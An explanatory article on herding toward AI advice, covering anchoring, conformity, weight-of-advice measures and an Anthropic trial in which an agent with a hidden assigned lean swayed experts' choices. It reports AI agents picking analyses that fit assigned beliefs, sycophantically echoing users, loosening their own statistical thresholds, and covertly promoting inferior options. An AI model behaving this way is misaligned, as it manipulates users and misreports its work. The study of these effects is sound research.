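# Do people herd toward AI suggestions, and how can one test for it?

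## What counts as herding toward an AI suggestion?

Herding toward an AI suggestion means moving one's own judgment toward an AI's answer because the AI gave it. People now commonly see an AI's answer before settling on their own. For example, a pathologist estimates how much of a tissue sample is tumour with a program's estimate on the same screen, or a student reads a chatbot's solution before attempting the problem. Their answers often agree with the AI's, but it is hard to tell whether that agreement is herding, partly because psychologists, economists and engineers studied the subject separately and use overlapping terms (anchoring, conformity, herding, automation bias) that mean different things.

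Suppose people glance for two seconds at a screen of red and blue dots, 50% of which are red, and estimate the percentage that are red. A coin flip decides whether each person first reads that an AI estimates 70%. People who see only the dots answer 60% on average, while those who first read the AI's estimate answer 65%.

Write *I* for the independent judgment, meaning what a person would answer without seeing the AI's suggestion; *A* for the suggestion; and *F* for the final judgment, which the person gives after seeing it. Here *I* is 60, *A* is 70 and *F* is 65. (Nobody can observe *I* for a person who has already read the 70, so the people who saw only the dots have to stand in.)

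The gap between 60 and the true 50 is the baseline bias, the systematic error in people's judgments before they see any AI suggestion. An observer who saw only the helped group would find people at 65, the AI at 70 and the truth at 50, and might blame the AI for all 15 points of error. The AI accounts for only 5 of them, and the other 10 are baseline bias in the same direction. A suggestion of 70 therefore lies *with the bias*. A suggestion of 30 would be just as wrong but *against the bias*, and any pull toward it would lower answers from 60, so nobody could mistake it for people's usual error, which is upward.

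Whether a suggestion moves people, why it moves them, and whether moving is a mistake are separate questions. In the dots case, the suggestion moved people away from the truth, but they didn't know the truth when they answered. If the AI had been far more accurate on earlier screens than a two-second glance, moving toward its suggestion was a sensible bet, even though it turned out wrong. So we can't conclude that people made a mistake just because they herded toward an AI.

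### Anchoring

The least flattering explanation of the 5 points is that 70 affected people only because it was a number they saw before answering. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the person, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People first said whether the true value was above or below the wheel's number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The 20-point difference between the medians was a bit over a third of the 55-point difference between the two uninformative wheel numbers.

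Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted too little from the result. A rival explanation is that people who consider whether the answer could be 65 think of facts that fit 65, and those facts then influence their estimate. Psychologists have not settled which explanation is right.

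Anchoring is the pull of a number or option seen beforehand, even one known to carry no information. The claim that uninformative numbers have this pull matters for the AI case, but it is the least certain part of the definition. In another well-known demonstration, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then bid on wine and computer equipment. People with higher digits tended to bid more, but quite a few bidders said afterwards that the digits told them something about the value. A few later experiments used anchors that were clearly random, generated by a die or a spreadsheet, and failed to find the effect. So when people don't believe the number is informative, anchoring may be weaker than the wheel experiment suggests.

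### Conformity

Conformity means bringing one's answer into line with other people's. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, put seven to nine male students in a room and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, these confederates unanimously gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject had to speak after hearing most of them. People matching the lines under ordinary conditions made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Against the majority, Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never went along with the majority's errors.

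Asch interviewed everyone afterwards, and the people who had yielded most gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along in order "not to spoil your results." Both groups behaved the same way, so an experimenter who recorded only their answers could not have told them apart.

The same year, the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named the two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says as evidence about reality. In the dots case, informational conformity is answering 65 because one thinks the AI's answer is probably informative. Normative influence leads a person to meet another's expectations, so normative conformity is answering 65 because disagreeing feels illegitimate or likely to have bad consequences.

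They also tried to pull the two apart by varying who could see whom. Students judged lines as in Asch's experiment, with three other people giving wrong answers on 24 judgments:

- Face to face, students followed the others into an average of 7.08 errors.
- Behind partitions, answering by button, they made 5.92.
- Behind the same partitions, but with theatre tickets promised to the groups that made the fewest errors, they made 12.47.

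The last figure is surprising because a reward for accuracy doubled the errors. The reward turned strangers into a team, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, that they felt an obligation to the others. Normative pressure can evidently be strong. But students behind partitions still made 5.92 errors on average, while Asch's subjects averaged less than one when they judged alone. Most of the conformity therefore remained when the audience was mostly gone, though some students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining conformity to people treating the others' answers as evidence.

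They also discuss a measuring instrument that has never failed you but now contradicts your eyes about which of two lines is longer. You might well change your mind, they argue, but one could hardly call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense." That indirect sense deserves some attention for AI, because people at a hospital that logs every override might disapprove of a doctor who overrides a program, even though the program itself does not.

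Asch's 36.8% error rate does not carry over directly to AI advice, because an AI is usually one voice and his subjects faced a larger group. A single opponent moved them to error only 3.6% of the time, two opponents 13.6%, and three 31.8%, while larger majorities added little. However, Asch's lines were easier to judge than dots seen for two seconds, and people may follow others more when the task is harder. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students followed the others somewhat more often when the lines had disappeared before anyone answered. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's hypothesis that uncertainty about one's own judgment strengthens both normative and informational influence.

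### Herding, deference and automation bias

Economists use "herding" in a narrower sense. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose, end up doing what others do instead of using their own information. Each person in the model acts reasonably. For example, someone whose own glance at the dots suggested "less than half red" may have just watched two people with equally good eyesight choose "more than half". Joining them is reasonable because two glances outweigh one. But the next person in line learns nothing from that choice, so a long run of agreement (an information cascade) can rest on the first two glances alone.

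Herding toward an AI doesn't require a queue, but it can still involve setting aside private information to copy. Suppose someone estimates 60 from a glance and the AI suggests 70. If they answer 70, they have discarded their own estimate, while if they answer 65, they have combined it with the suggestion. Both answers count as herding toward the AI in the broad sense, but only 70 is deference, which means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own, for whatever reason.

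Those reasons vary. One person may have looked again and decided that the AI was right, while another may never have formed an estimate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a discrete task to a tool such as a calculator. The distinction is real, but it concerns what happened before the answer, and a 70 on the answer sheet is compatible with both surrender and careful checking.

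The term "automation bias" comes from human factors, the study of people operating machines, and much of the early work was in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they act on bad advice. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would not.

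Unlike the other terms, "automation bias" implies a mistake, namely that the person gave the AI's information too much weight relative to their own. Giving it too little weight is automation neglect. Which label fits depends on how accurate the AI generally is, and you can't tell that from the person's answer alone. If the AI's 70 was a random guess, a final answer of 65 shows automation bias. If the AI had come within two points of the truth on hundreds of earlier screens, the same 65 shows neglect, even though the AI was badly wrong on this screen.

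A real study closely resembles the dots case and shows how the terms overlap in practice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on display. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been right alone and then accepted a wrong figure from the AI, and found a rate of about 7%. They also modelled the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier figure and the AI's, and found that the expert's figure had only slightly more weight. They interpreted this as anchoring, which they treat as one facet of automation bias.

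As a count of harmful switches, the 7% fits the definition of automation bias fairly well. The anchoring label is more doubtful, because a number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about tumours, while this AI's suggestions evidently did, since the experts' estimates improved overall with its help. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice would generally be rational. An expert who moved halfway may have been anchored on the number or may have trusted a useful instrument. Weight of advice, the share of the distance from *I* to *A* that a person moves, would be one half in either case.

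### What each explanation predicts

Separating the explanations requires changing the situation and seeing whether the pull changes too. Informational conformity depends on belief in the source, while anchoring does not. Normative conformity requires an audience or authority whose disapproval matters. The three explanations therefore predict different changes to the 5 points in the dots example.

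| Change to the dots experiment | Anchoring | Informational conformity | Normative conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that the 70 is a random number | Pull remains | Pull disappears | Pull disappears, unless someone still expects agreement |
| People learn that the AI has a poor record | Pull remains | Pull shrinks | Pull remains if an employer still expects agreement |
| Answers become private and untraceable | Pull remains | Pull remains | Pull disappears |

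Each of these predictions assumes that only one of the three influences is at work, but people may well be subject to all three at once. If the pull toward the AI's suggestion shrank by half when answers became private, that would suggest a mixture.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, come close to running the privacy test. In their experiment, 165 people in Russia faced trolley-style moral dilemmas after hearing answers that went against common moral opinion. The answers came from six confederates on a video call, from a synthetic voice that participants took for an AI, or from the same kind of voice giving a sentence or two of justification. Participants answered aloud and then on an individual form. Their spoken and written answers differed in 56.15% of cases with the human majority, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the plain AI.

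This looks like normative conformity toward people and hardly any toward machines. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The 0.8% is weak evidence, though, because the plain AI had less influence to begin with, so people had little to take back in private. The 2.6% is better evidence, since Venerina and colleagues found that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did. But that comparison is still between six humans and one AI, and in Asch's data, going from one opponent to six raised errors from 3.6% to 35.2%. Some of the gap may therefore be due to group size rather than the difference between people and machines.

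Several AIs together might then exert the pressure that one does not. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better*. They had 348 people in Japan predict things like whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year, then see advice from one, three or five AIs and answer again. In the part of the study that varied the number of AIs, average ratings of felt pressure stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not rise steadily with the number of AIs. Felt pressure was associated with switching to the AIs' answer in only one of nine groups, which is not much more than chance would produce. A few participants did describe normative pressure, including one who faced a majority of AIs and wrote, "I felt I had to go along."

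## How can an experiment tell influence from coincidence?

An experimenter has to know how strongly an AI's suggestion influences people before finding out why it does. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, which is how often people's final answers match the AI's, but by itself it proves nothing about influence. If the final estimates of a hospital's pathologists match a program's in 90% of cases, the pathologists may have copied the program whenever they felt unsure, or they may have ignored it completely and reached the same estimates on their own.

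### Agreement without influence

A person and an AI often agree because they have the same evidence. Suppose both estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen are red. If some screens are 20% red and others 80%, people give higher estimates on the redder screens, and so does any reasonably good AI. Their answers rise and fall together even if the people never see the AI's.

A person and an AI can make similar errors without either influencing the other, because AI systems often learn from human judgments. Suppose people overestimate red because red dots stand out, and a developer trained the AI on people's estimates rather than on true counts. The AI would then overestimate red too, so the person's 60 and the AI's 70 could both be too high for the same reason. Subtracting the true percentage from both answers and checking whether the errors match would therefore remove only the agreement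 that comes from both being right.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may share people's expectations. In a medical experiment from *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed data in which an exposure did harm. They found the harm every time when the exposure was alcohol, which most people would expect to be harmful, but 88 percentage points less often when harm went against expectation. Instructions that named the causal effect to estimate cut the gap to 72 points, and instructions that also identified which variables came after the exposure cut it to 54. A doctor who already expected alcohol to be harmful would probably agree with the agent's report on alcohol even without being influenced by it.

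In a chat, the person can also influence the AI. Suppose someone types "this looks about 60% red to me, what do you think?" and the model answers 62. The two answers may be close only because the model moved toward the user's estimate, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how easily this could happen. In its experiments, AI agents with opposing assigned beliefs analysed the same data to answer the same question, on topics from political science, public health, psychology and biology. They reported different and often opposite conclusions, although nobody had asked them for a particular result. After exploring the data, they tended to select final analyses that fitted their assigned belief. A user who mentions an opinion in a prompt gives the model much the same cue, although a user's opinion is not quite the same as an assigned belief.

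An AI can also yield only in its wording. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a prompt pushed agents toward a verdict in favour of the hypothesis. One agent's numerical estimates barely changed, while its written conclusions complied almost completely. In one run it loosened its own threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. A researcher who compared a user's opinion with that agent's output would find close agreement with the written conclusion but might find none with the estimates, and the user's opinion would not have changed in either case.

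### How much agreement to expect from no influence

A short derivation shows how badly these other sources of agreement can mislead. Suppose each final judgment is a weighted average of the independent judgment and the suggestion:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

Here *w* is the weight people give the AI, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they copy it. A researcher has the final judgments and the suggestions for many cases, but not the independent judgments. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts *F* from *A*. The slope of that line is Cov(*F*, *A*)/Var(*A*), where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance measures how much one quantity varies. Substituting the weighted average for *F* gives

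Cov(*F*, *A*) = (1 − *w*)·Cov(*I*, *A*) + *w*·Var(*A*)

and dividing by Var(*A*) gives

slope = *w* + (1 − *w*)·Cov(*I*, *A*)/Var(*A*)

The researcher wants to estimate *w*, but the slope also includes a term for how closely the AI's suggestions track what people would have answered anyway. If *I* and *A* have equal variances, Cov(*I*, *A*)/Var(*A*) is their correlation. If that correlation is 0.6, which is unremarkable for two judges of the same material, the slope is 0.6 even when people ignore the AI (*w* = 0). If they give the AI a weight of 0.3, the slope is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. This substantial influence raises the slope by only 0.12, and a researcher who took 0.72 for the weight would report more than twice its true value.

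The same slope of 0.72 is compatible with anything from no influence to a great deal:

| Correlation between *I* and *A* | Weight on the AI (*w*) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Even with a million cases, the researcher would know very precisely that the slope is 0.72 but wouldn't know which row is true.

The problem is worse when the model yields to the user. Suppose the model's first answers are unrelated to the user's and have the same variance, but the model moves a share *v* of the way toward the user's answer before it replies. If the user ignores the reply, the slope is *v*/[(1 − *v*)² + *v*²]. That is about 0.52 for *v* = 0.3 and exactly 1 for *v* = 0.5, which is the same slope as for users who copy the reply.

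An experiment can record *I* by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. But people may change a judgment just because they are judging again (second-look drift), and committing to a first answer may change how they treat the suggestion. A cleaner method is to choose something about the AI by coin flip, because the result can't depend on what people would have thought without the AI.

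### What to randomise

The simplest design is to randomise whether people see the AI at all, as in the dots case. Comparing those who see it with those who don't identifies the total effect of having the AI, which is probably the effect a hospital cares about when deciding whether to buy a program.

Comparing a group that has an AI with a group that doesn't is less useful for studying herding, because an AI can affect people in ways other than through its opinion. People estimating a number of dots may spend less time looking at them if they have seen an AI's estimate. An AI that writes code or finds documents also changes how long the work takes and which mistakes people make. The difference between the groups includes all of these effects. The comparison can also miss herding when the AI suggests what people already think. If people average 60 without the AI and the AI also suggests 60,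 the average will stay at 60 even if everyone copies it.

An experimenter can partly separate influence from coincidence by making the AI err on purpose and counting how often people give the same wrong answer. Asch's experiment did this with confederates in place of an AI. His lines were so easy to judge that coincidence was a poor explanation when someone repeated the majority's error.

On harder tasks, a match with the AI's planted mistake may be coincidence, because some people will make that mistake without any help, particularly if people already tend to err in that direction. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same question without seeing the planted error. Even then, the experiment shows only how people respond to bad suggestions, not whether they give proper weight to good ones. People may also notice a run of planted errors and stop trusting the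 AI, which would make its usual influence look smaller than it is.

Randomising the content of the suggestion avoids most of these difficulties. Everyone works with the AI, on the same screen and with the same instructions, and a coin flip determines whether it estimates 70 or 30. People's own answers would be unrelated to the coin flip, so on average Cov(*I*, *A*) is zero and the slope is *w*. If people would average 60 on their own and move halfway toward either number, those who see 70 answer 65 on average and those who see 30 answer 45. The suggestions differ by 40 points and the answers by 20, which gives a weight of one half. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct answer or what anyone thought beforehand.

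Effort and time also largely cancel out, since both groups have the AI. A surprising suggestion of 30 may still make people look at the dots longer, but the content of the suggestion caused that, so it counts as part of the content's effect.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues used a version of this design. Their 233 participants rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. The advisor was neutral, had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, or had that aim and also used established influence tactics. Preferences shifted toward the inferior options when the advisor had the hidden aim. Since everyone consulted an AI, the presence of an AI can't by itself explain that shift.

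Randomised content has its own drawbacks. An experimenter with only the 70 and 30 groups learns how far apart the two suggestions push people, but not what people would have answered without a suggestion. Studies of biased judges need a third group for this reason. The experiment is also somewhat artificial if the AI is made to give an estimate that the experimenter knows is wrong. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing questions on which either answer is defensible.

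### The Anthropic trial

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then made a policy recommendation. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

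The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes part of the setting in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). A fictional farming cooperative offers its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% have enrolled. The board wants to keep the service only if it raises productivity by about 3% to 4%, but has not defined productivity. The analysts had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert.

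Each analyst faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

- Measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time (difference-in-differences), or compare their levels with statistical adjustments.
- Estimate the effect for enrolled farms, or for the full membership.
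- Count every farm equally, or weight farms by production.
- Recommend rolling the service out, or discontinuing it.

Each of the first four choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Because the threshold was 3% to 4%, a shift of that size was enough to change the recommendation.

For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the agent received its side through a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user. The instructions required the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned side.

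On the four analytical decisions, analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. To show influence, that rate has to be compared with the rate expected without it, which is 50% because a coin flip decided which way the agent leaned. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own. Without any influence, analysts would match an agent that leans toward yield per hectare 90% of the time and one that leans the other way 10% of the time. The two leans are equally likely, so the average is 50%, and it would be the same whatever analysts preferred.

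Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate is the difference between the two groups in how often analysts chose a given option, which was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). This is consistent with the 86% agreement rate: if analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, the difference is 72 points. Assuming nobody chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched the agent by chance. So 14 of the 86 percentage points of agreement are coincidence, even in a trial with very strong influence.

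Assigning the agent's lean by coin also makes its suggestions vary, which they would hardly do in ordinary use. According to KIberblick, when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Almost everyone would get the same suggestion from such an agent, so there would be hardly any variation in *A* to show how people's choices depend on it. If the analysts had mostly chosen those five options too, nobody could have told whether they were following the agent or standard practice.

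The result can't be explained by the agent changing its mind either. Its instructions allowed this, so it may sometimes have come to agree with an analyst. But the 72-point difference is between analysts grouped by the coin flip, regardless of what the agent ended up arguing. An agent that gave in to analysts would shrink this difference, so a stubborn agent could have a larger effect.

A comparison of people with and without the agent would have been much harder to interpret. Eleven further analysts did the task without AI. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives their median time as 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses without AI and 6% of those with it. If the two groups had recommended different policies, the cause could have been the agent's opinion, the time saved or the smaller number of flaws. 新智元 reports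 that the eleven chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the other analysts from the start.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. KIberblick adds that many analysts probably had no opinion yet. The 86% is therefore less striking than it sounds, because a person with no view on whether to weight farms by production has no independent judgment to give up, or at least none already formed.

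The cases in which analysts had already taken a side are therefore more informative. When the agent then argued for the opposite option, analysts switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them (p < 0.001). This implies that about 7% switched even when the agent agreed. People sometimes change their minds without being contradicted, so subtracting that 7% shows how much of the switching the agent's disagreement caused.

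Here the analysts already had a view, and more than half of those the agent opposed dropped it. But the sample is small. If the agent spoke first on 77% of at most 200 analytical decisions, analysts had taken a side beforehand on perhaps 46, and the agent would have opposed them on about half of those. The effect is large enough to stand out even in so small a sample, but 53 points is a rough estimate.

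### The final recommendation

The agent's direct effect on the recommendation itself was much less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent leaned toward it (p = 0.069). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1 to +35 points. The agent's direct influence on the recommendation may have been nil, or half as large as its influence on the analytical decisions, so the result is not evidence that experts keep control of the decision that counts.

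Herdağdelen and colleagues also checked whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as discontinuing the service after estimating a benefit well above the threshold. The lean raised the rate of such conflicts by 23 points, but this result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

The direct effect is likely to be weaker because an analyst who has just estimated a 6% benefit and knows that the board wants 3% to 4% has little left to decide. The agent may already have influenced the recommendation through the choices that produced the 6%. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each analyst recommended rollout or discontinuation using only the leans on the four analytical decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

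Coin flips had set the leans, so the analysts' own opinions are not a plausible explanation for this link. The link needs to be replicated, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of at most 50 recommendations, and a prediction from four inputs can pick up some noise in a sample that small. But it suggests looking for influence in the earlier steps too, which an experiment that randomised only the final suggestion would miss.

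### What the analysts remembered

After the task, analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's position was assigned, and analysts who followed the agent on every decision were just as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

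Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This seems right, and the problem predates AI agents. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgment.

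However, the 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. When asked why they measured yield per hectare, most people would give a reason without adding where they first heard it. An analyst could know that the reason came from the agent and still not mention the agent. The coin flips are much better evidence than either kind of self-report, because they show influence whether or not anyone noticed it or wanted to mention it.

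### Persuasion or going along

Randomising the agent's lean shows that the agent caused the choices, but not how. The agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An analyst who adopted its option may have weighed the argument and found it convincing, or may have accepted the option to get on with the work. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants "were persuaded or went along."

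The trial had no condition in which analysts read the same one-sided arguments in, say, an anonymous leaflet, so it is unclear whether the result counts as herding toward an AI. If the leaflet had also moved them by 72 points, the trial would mainly be evidence that one-sided arguments sway people with weak prior views. If it had moved them by 20, most of the effect would depend on the agent. The trial also had no condition in which the agent named an option without giving reasons, and reasons may matter a lot, as they seemed to in Venerina and colleagues' experiment.

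The analysts' behavior during the task only hints at whether they were persuaded or just went along. On 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. The repeated talking points look more like persuasion, but someone who went along without much thought and then had to write a justification would also use the arguments on the screen. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, likened the result to classic subliminal manipulation. That comparison goes further than the evidence, since the agent argued openly and both options were defensible.

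The sample of 50 is small, but a difference of 72 points is far too large to be due to chance. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. For this finding, the small sample is a serious limitation. Even a sizeable difference between novices and veterans could go undetected, and almost a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. The experiment also used only one task, with synthetic data from a field that was new to the participants. Agricultural economists might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

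Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, which normally prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. But the first 17 participants had already started by then, so the protection is incomplete for about a third of the sample. It's hard to see how this could have produced the 72-point effect, because the coin flips were random from the start and almost any reasonable analysis would find an effect that large. The choice of analysis could more easily have changed the borderline result, the 17-point difference in the final recommendation, but they reported that as not significant.

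## How is the pull of a suggestion measured?

The Anthropic trial counted choices between two options. When the answer is a number, experimenters can also measure how far a suggestion moves each person, usually with the judge-advisor design. A person (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate (the advice), and then gives a final estimate. The advisor may be another participant, an expert or an algorithm, and the judge can ignore the advice.

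Suppose someone first estimates that 40% of the dots on a screen are red, then reads that an AI estimates 60%, and finally answers 46%. They have moved 6 of the 20 points between their first estimate and the AI's:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*) = (46 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.3

This is the same *w* as before, except that the experimenter calculates it for one person at a time, using their first estimate as *I*. It is negative if the person moved away from the suggestion and above 1 if they went past it. Dividing by the distance puts percentages, dates and kilometres on one scale.

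### How far people move toward human advice

People usually move about a third of the way toward another person's estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range for the average weight. Pooling 346 measurements from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants, gives an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). That may be a little too high, because statistical checks suggest that studies with low weights are missing from the literature. These weights count as underuse of advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates would mean a weight of 0.5.

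In the pooled data, the weight people gave to advice depended most on what they had heard about the advisor. It was 0.48 for advisors who sounded good, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those who sounded poor. The last two figures are not reliably different, so people may treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one. When people knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Age, gender and how individualistic the culture was made no detectable difference.

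Most of these data come from anonymous laboratory tasks with little at stake. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) analyses a Norwegian television game show in which contestants made numerical estimates and asked for advice, and finds an average weight of 0.58. The average weight is evidently not always about a third. Unlike the laboratory participants, the contestants played in public, played for high stakes, and had sought the advice, so it is unclear which of these differences raised the weight.

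Weights for algorithmic advice are often higher. Rosbach and colleagues cite averages of about 0.45 in experiments on algorithmic advice and 0.54 among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. The tasks and the quality of the advice also differed, so these figures don't show that people prefer algorithms. A fair comparison would give everyone the same advice and vary only whether they are told it came from a person or an algorithm.

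### Where the ratio goes wrong

If someone's first estimate is 60 and the AI also suggests 60, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator is zero. Researchers usually drop such cases, but the suggestion may still have had an effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which advice raised people's confidence more the closer it was to their first estimate, and could do so even when they left the estimate unchanged. A weight of zero therefore doesn't prove that someone made no use of the advice.

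The ratio can also become very large when the two estimates are close. Someone who first says 58, sees 60 and ends at 61 has a weight of 3/2 = 1.5. They moved only 3 points, but their weight is five times that of the person who went from 40 to 46. If nine other people each score 0.3, this one case raises the average from 0.3 to 0.42.

Many researchers therefore clip the weights, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This can make a suggestion appear to have influence when it had none. Suppose everyone starts at 40, the AI suggests 60, and everyone ignores it. On a second look, half of them happen to answer 44 and half 36. Their weights of 0.2 and −0.2 correctly average to 0, but after clipping, the weights are 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.1. Clipping values above 1 lowers the average instead, so the net distortion depends on how many values fall below 0 and how many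 fall above 1.

Another remedy uses absolute distances: |*F* − *I*|/(|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|). The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show which direction people moved. The table compares the three measures for someone who starts at 40 and sees a suggestion of 60.

| Final judgment | Weight of advice | Clipped weight | Absolute-distance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
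| 36 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 44 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 46 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

A person who changes their estimate from 40 to 30 after reading a suggestion of 60 scores 0.25 on the absolute-distance index, almost as much as someone who moves toward the suggestion, from 40 to 46.

Even when every individual weight is sensible, an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the AI's suggestion, or that half the people ignored it and half copied it. Suppose the true value is 40, everyone starts there, and the AI wrongly suggests 60. In the first case, everyone answers 50. In the second case, half the people answer 40 and the other half answer 60. If a patient gets a treatment only when the answer exceeds 55, no one in the first case would treat the patient wrongly, but half the people in the second case would.

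Real weights bunched up in this way in the three datasets that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, with one peak at 0, one at 1 and a third in between. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice taking in two steps. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. One of the reanalysed studies had found that people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from other people. In the two-step model, this difference came from the first step. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, but those who compromised didn't move noticeably further toward an algorithm's advice than toward a person's.

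Outright adoption is still fairly rare. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the two-step model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A typical average of 0.3 could arise if 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and 50% move 40% of the way toward it.

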